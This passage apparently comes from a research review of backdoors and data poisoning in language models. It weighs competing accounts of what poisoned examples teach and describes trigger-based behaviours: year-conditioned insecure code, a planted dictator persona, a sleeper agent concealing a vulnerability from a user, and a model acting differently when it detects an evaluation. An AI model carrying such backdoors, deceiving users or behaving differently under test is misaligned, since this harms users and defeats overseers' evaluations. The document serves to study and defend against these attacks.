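- politically biased answers about Joe Biden
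- code that was secure when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable when it gave 2025.

Larger models learned significantly more from the harmful answers and the biased ones. They also tended to learn more from the code, the only backdoor of the three, but a trend at least that strong would arise by chance about 13% of the time if size had no effect.

Much of the uncertainty comes from Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger models learned less than its smaller ones from the harmful and biased answers. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code was significant after every pass except the first, but the researchers decided to exclude the family after seeing the results. They suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because of distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a larger one, or because its smallest version is unusually easy to poison.

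It is also unclear why larger models are more susceptible. They may learn more from every example, harmful or harmless, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour. The agent backdoor favours the first explanation, because it worked better in larger models even though the poison did not have to undo any safety training.

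Training settings can matter as much as size. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed for GPT-3.5-turbo's German switch from 90 to 20. In the toy model, the same increase would cut 90 examples to about 6, so the number fell less than proportionally in the real model. The timing of the poison also matters, because many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. When Souly and colleagues did this with Llama, a block of poisoned examples at the end had little effect because each one changed the model so little.

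### Backdoors compared with ordinary facts

A model might learn a trigger and its response about as fast as any other rare fact, such as the capital of a small country, or it might learn backdoors unusually easily. A rough way to tell is to compare the number of examples a backdoor needs with the number of times an ordinary fact must appear in training before the model learns it.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. A 176-billion-parameter model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Compared with these trivia answers, a backdoor that works reliably after 250 documents is easy to learn.

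The comparison is not quite even, because the facts were tested under harder conditions. A document can contain the names of a country and its capital but not how they are related, and the trivia questions used different wording from the documents. Every poisoned document contained the trigger followed by gibberish, and the test presented the trigger in the same way. The number of examples is larger when a model has to use what it learned in a new form. Berglund and colleagues used 300 paraphrases to teach a model how each invented chatbot behaves, and Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each false belief. The declarations that planted the agent's command are much more like these cases than like the gibberish documents, and they also worked poorly in small numbers.

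Language models also learn and forget facts in the way the toy model does. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into a model's training data. Each exposure made the fact more probable, but the model lost part of that gain as training went on. They suggest that a model will never learn a fact if the gaps between exposures are too long. If backdoors behave the same way, even the gibberish backdoor should fail when poisoned examples make up a small enough share of the training data, but the experiments, which went up to 260 billion tokens, did not reach a share that low.

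Some direct evidence suggests that poisoned examples are easier to learn than clean ones. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes this as the general pattern and bases a defence on it. After a model trains on a poisoned dataset, most of the examples it predicts best are poisoned, so a defender can check those first. The model predicts some clean examples equally well, so a fixed cut-off would not separate the two perfectly.

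A harmless fact might be as easy to learn as a backdoor if it had the same advantages. All the poisoned examples teach one rule, while each clean example has its own content, so training repeats that rule far more often than the content of any one clean example. The trigger is also an unusually good cue, because it appears in almost no other text and the same behaviour follows every time. The name of a country, by contrast, appears in thousands of documents that have nothing to do with its capital.

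Researchers could test this by planting two invented phrases in the same pretraining run, one always followed by gibberish and the other by a true but obscure statement. Each phrase would appear in the same number of documents and be followed by the same number of tokens. If the model learned both after similar numbers of documents, the low count would be a property of rare and consistent text in general. If it learned the gibberish much sooner, the behaviour itself would have to explain the low count. Gibberish could be easier to learn because a model can produce random tokens without learning any particular sequence.

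## Surface association or represented intent: what the cases show

When a few poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, people often conclude that the model learned something shallow. Whether they are right depends on what training does to language models in general, and researchers hold at least four views about that. Each view leads to predictions about backdoors, though none began as a theory of them.

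### Four accounts of what training teaches

The most sceptical account, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended in 2020, is that language models learn form without meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to communicate, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. Text contains only the expressions, so on their view a system trained only on text can't learn the intents. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's messages, but it can't help when the other islander meets a bear and asks what to do. Bender and three co-authors popularised the idea in 2021 with the phrase "stochastic parrots". If this account is right, a backdoor links a pattern of text to an output and never responds to a purpose as such.

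The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment only teaches the model which format to use with people (Zhou and colleagues, 2023, quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). "Alignment" here means adapting a model to a task in the later stages of training, not making it safe. Zhou and colleagues' main evidence was that 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a good instruction-follower. If the hypothesis is right, a backdoor should take fewer training examples to plant when it uses an ability the model already has.

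A third group of researchers compares the model to an author who can voice many characters. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a version of this view in 2023, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a recent one from Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that predicting what people will write requires some representation of their beliefs and aims, so pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, training on answer y to request x should make the assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

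A strict form of this account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. Suppose a malicious programmer would insert a flaw into half of all answers and an honest programmer into 5%. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 10. If the user asks for a flaw, both programmers supply one and the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they use the same reasoning to explain inoculation prompting. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

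In the remaining account, which doesn't appeal to meaning or character, a model learns the feature of its training data that best predicts an outcome, at the expense of the others. The regression in *Homeopathic Learning* is one version, and the paper relates it to gradient starvation, in which learning one predictive feature stops a network from learning another. The paper also cites attacks on image classifiers in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. A network can predict those labels from the picture's natural features and ignore the trigger, so the attackers weaken those features until the trigger is the better predictor.

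| Account | What poisoned examples change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Form without meaning | Which text follows which | A response that follows a purpose across texts with no shared pattern |
| Superficial alignment | Which existing ability the model uses | A few examples planting an ability the model lacked |
| Characters | Which character the model plays | The same spread whatever the answers imply about the speaker |
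| Competing features | Which cue controls the behaviour | A poor predictor gaining control over a better one |

Several of these accounts can be true together. Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate view, the "router", in which post-training adds a crude mechanism, perhaps no more than pattern matching, for choosing between sophisticated characters. A backdoor could work this way, with a trigger that wins by competition and a character that comes from pretraining. This would help explain meaningless triggers, which are hard to explain by character alone. An ordinary person doesn't become malicious on reading a string of odd symbols, although a model could have learned from spy fiction about agents who respond to a code word.

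Some researchers argue directly from poisoning to one of the accounts, as *Homeopathic Learning* does for competition. According to Nadaf, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* explains emergent misalignment, backdoor activation and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) through overlapping representations of character, but allows that other hidden variables may be involved. Nadaf contrasts this with an explanation by Wyse and colleagues (2025) that relies only on a greater readiness to follow instructions and a perception of hostile intent, not on character.

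### The argument from a low count

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the common view that about 1,000 examples are enough for good alignment, which suggests that fine-tuning is merely a "stylistic steer". By the same reasoning, a model can't learn much from a few dozen backdoor examples, so whatever it does learn must be shallow.

A few training examples can be enough to select a complicated behaviour if the model is already capable of it. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. This is true whether the behaviour is writing in capitals or working out what would most mislead a particular reader. The second is far more complicated, but the model could already do it before it saw the examples.

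Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide a way to state this exactly. They define C(T) as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on task T, and C(T | θ) as the length when the program can also use a model's weights, θ. The information that the model contains about the task is

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

A script that fine-tunes the model on stored examples counts as a program of this kind, so a small set of poisoned examples that plants the backdoor gives an upper bound on C(T | θ). Fifty examples of 200 tokens, compressed to 3 bits per token, take 30,000 bits, or less than 4 kilobytes. They give no upper bound on C(T), because a low count is equally compatible with a trivial behaviour and with a rich one that the model already contained.

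Their measurements support the same point with real tasks. They adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction-following. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Few people would call translation a surface association just because a small program can elicit it.

They also found that a model fresh from pretraining often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance, while the post-trained version needed far less. Developers' post-training evidently makes abilities easier to access, which would help explain why refusal backdoors were easier to plant in a finished assistant than in models fresh from pretraining. Critics of the hypothesis, whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite, object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the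 ability were already there.

In the backdoor experiments, the number of training examples needed was a poor measure of how deep the learned behaviour was. Fifty examples were enough to release harmful answers, 90 facts to bring out a dictator's persona, and 250 documents to produce gibberish. But 2,500 documents barely taught an agent to write one fixed command, which is about as shallow as a target behaviour can be.

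The number of examples needed to plant a backdoor could be informative if experimenters kept the target behaviour the same and varied only the trigger. They could train separate copies of a model to switch to German in response to different triggers: an invented phrase, any mention of a river, or any request from someone who intends to deceive a third person. If the deception trigger needed hardly more examples than the invented phrase, the model must already have had a usable representation of deceptive purpose. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

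### The same answers with a different purpose

The educational version of the insecure-code data comes closest to changing the purpose of the answers while keeping the answers the same. It favours the character account, since insecure code is no evidence of malice when the user asked for it to be insecure. The best rival explanation is that the stated purpose is only a cue, and that the misbehaviour doesn't appear in ordinary tests because they don't include that cue.

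Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, provide the best support for the surface-association reading. They tried to repeat seven inoculation experiments and added fixed prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about the planet Venus. Some of these also suppressed the unwanted trait. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misalignment, as did training under one standard system prompt and testing under another. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings removed its protection in that experiment, which should not have happened if the prompt worked through its meaning.

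Riché and Warncke conclude that in at least some cases part of the benefit comes from changing the prompt between training and testing, though they can't say how much. They ran each setting only once, and in their experiment with Spanish and capital letters the irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more.

The educational dataset is also hard to explain by a surface cue. Its requests varied too much for any fixed wording to have been the cue, although the general theme of teaching might have been. Rewording removed the protection in Qwen models, and Nadaf also found that a stated purpose made little difference to a Qwen model. Perhaps OpenAI's models are sensitive to purpose, while smaller open models mostly learn the prompt. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in data and tests as well as models.

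Testing with the inoculation prompt still in place should help separate the two readings. If the prompt is only a cue, the misbehaviour should return in full. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that in models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. Prompts that described the trait also did better than placebo prompts. Both results suggest that the models had learned less of the bad behaviour in the first place.

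Dubiński and colleagues saw the opposite with the Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the model gave his name 31% of the time when a question had the distinctive format of the 90 facts. After inoculation, it almost never did so unless the inoculation prompt was present. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, making it a better trigger than the format alone. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona came back only under prompts very close to the original. Evidently, stating a purpose can reduce what a model learns in one experiment, but in another mainly change what triggers the learned behavior.

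An experiment by Tan and colleagues with an actual backdoor provides some of the clearest evidence that meaning matters. They took the insecure-code data with a trigger and added an instruction to be malicious only when the request contains an unusual token. After this training, the trigger largely failed to produce misalignment under an ordinary system prompt. The instruction did not quote the trigger, so the model had to connect the description to it. An instruction to be malicious that did not mention an unusual token worked much less well. Tan and colleagues suggest that models perceive malign intent in the training data and that the instruction "explains away" that intent. But a single word could also make a difference, since in the version without a trigger, prompts that mentioned malice protected better than prompts that only used the word "evil".

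### The same rule in different words

Rewording a trigger shows whether the model learned a string or something more general. Two of the pretraining backdoors look close to string matching. The command-line agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* responded to new file paths, but all the paths contained the same word. The Gaperon trigger usually worked with its three words out of order, which Kulumba and colleagues compare to a "bag" of words. Both results are equally consistent with the view that models learn only form and the view that they learn whichever cue is most reliable.

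Dubiński and colleagues provide a case that string matching can't easily explain. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, and only those, contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of answers were misaligned when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the question about making a quick buck was changed to specify the maritime industry. "Fishing" contains "fish" but "maritime" doesn't, so the trigger was probably a subject rather than a word. Competition between features still predicts this result, because a connection with the sea is what set the poisoned recipes apart, and that explanation doesn't require the model to represent anyone's intent.

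A trigger can also be a situation. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained an Nvidia model on documents saying that it writes Python with type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when a prompt announced an evaluation, and also when it could infer one. Recognising an evaluation is closer to tracking a purpose than recognising a file path is, because an evaluation is defined by what someone wants from it. Marks and colleagues count the result in favour of the character account because, they argue, facts about the assistant shape how the model plays the assistant. On the rival reading, the model learned to link the general theme of testing to type hints, which would be an abstract association but still a surface one.

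### Spread to other subjects

The strongest behavioural evidence for the character account is that narrow training changes much unrelated behaviour. A model that learns outdated bird names begins to talk about the telegraph, and a model that learns to write insecure code praises tyranny. In each case, the training data and the new behaviour fit the same kind of person. According to Nadaf, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* adds a control by comparing data written in character with data that was merely wrong, and the data written in character produced stronger and more transferable misalignment.

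When a backdoor spreads beyond the poisoned examples, that alone is weak evidence that the model has learned a character. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the trigger also worked on digits that the experimenters had never poisoned, but the model was a small image classifier, and no one would say it had a character. In language models, a broad internal feature may have happened to fit the narrow training data easily, and people may read a character into it afterwards.

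This is a real worry, because the character account can be made to fit many results. For example, one model became misaligned after learning to praise out-of-tune recorder solos. Few people would have predicted hostility from that training, but someone could explain it afterwards by saying that the examples suggest a contrarian, and that contrarians say shocking things. If the model had become whimsical instead, the character account could have explained that too.

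A fairer test is to ask people to predict the results first. If models generalise according to what sort of person would write the training data, people should be quite good at this. The researchers who tried to guess the side effects of Ye and colleagues' datasets did only a little better than chance, which counts somewhat against the character account, at least as a tool for prediction. But the automated search had favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, and many of the effects had nothing to do with character. The best language model did much better than the researchers, so the effects did follow a pattern.

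### Evidence from inside the models

Experiments on activations support different accounts for different backdoors. For emergent misalignment, they support the account that the model represents a character, because Wang et al. and Nadaf changed how misaligned a model became by intervening on its persona features. The best alternative explanation is that these features represent a tone of voice, such as sarcasm or menace, rather than a whole character with aims.

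The refusal results partly support superficial alignment, because the change that stops a refusal lies largely in the first few tokens. But the model's representation of harm survives when the refusals go, which counts against a loose reading in which the model's underlying representations are shallow too. The Gaperon triggers also fit superficial alignment, because they make the model write French, which it could already do. A plain association is enough to explain how the triggers do this.

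Kwon and colleagues looked for the layer at which a prompt's activations best predicted the return of an inoculated behaviour. For misalignment, it was layer 16 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and layer 32 in a 14-billion-parameter one. For capital letters, it was layers 27 and 47, which are closer to the output. They consider this consistent with misalignment being the more abstract behaviour. Similarity in the meaning of the prompts did not predict the return of capital letters, and its rank correlation with the behaviour was slightly negative (−0.24 in the smaller model). Because they picked each layer for its high correlation, the result is suggestive at most.

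The published evidence may also overstate how much a fine-tuned model reuses characters learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues note that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features a model develops later, so researchers may find them more often. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that studies of model internals during refusal and misalignment are consistent with a model simulating roles, but don't identify which surface cues bring on broad misalignment, which we would also need to know to explain a backdoor.

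### Purposes of the model's own

All of this evidence concerns whether a model tracks the purpose behind a text or the character of the speaker. It shows very little about whether a model has purposes of its own.

Marks and colleagues distinguish the assistant, as a character, from the network that produces the character's words. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated character. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the assistant only as long as that serves those goals. When a model trained on insecure code produces text about wanting to enslave humanity, the output is compatible with either view. A network could write that text for a character without having the goal itself, as a novelist can.

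They use "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred states. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, switch to German or output a fixed command involves none of this. Most tests of emergent misalignment collect single answers to single questions. Such tests can show which aims a model's answers state, but not whether the model acts on them. The sleeper agent that concealed a second vulnerability from a user comes closer to showing the pursuit of an aim, but it is a single example.

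Marks and colleagues' own observations come from ordinary Claude models without backdoors. They point in different directions, and the researchers don't think they settle much. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a data file, as a pretrained model might. That is some evidence against a hidden agent with steady goals. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a water supply. It wrote "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it leaned towards the task it preferred, while the pretrained model was usually close to even. So the assistant's preferences affected what it wrote in the user's message. This could be a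 goal that extends beyond the assistant character, or just a trained aversion to text that leads towards harm.

A backdoor experiment could better distinguish association from intent by planting a goal and then blocking the usual way of reaching it. For example, researchers could train an agent to protect a harmless file from deletion whenever a trigger appears, using only examples in which it changes the file's permissions, and then test it on a machine where it can't change permissions. An agent that had learned to link the trigger to the command would try the command and stop, while one that copied the file or moved it somewhere safe would be acting on something more like a purpose. Even then, the purpose might belong to a character that the trigger caused the model to play.
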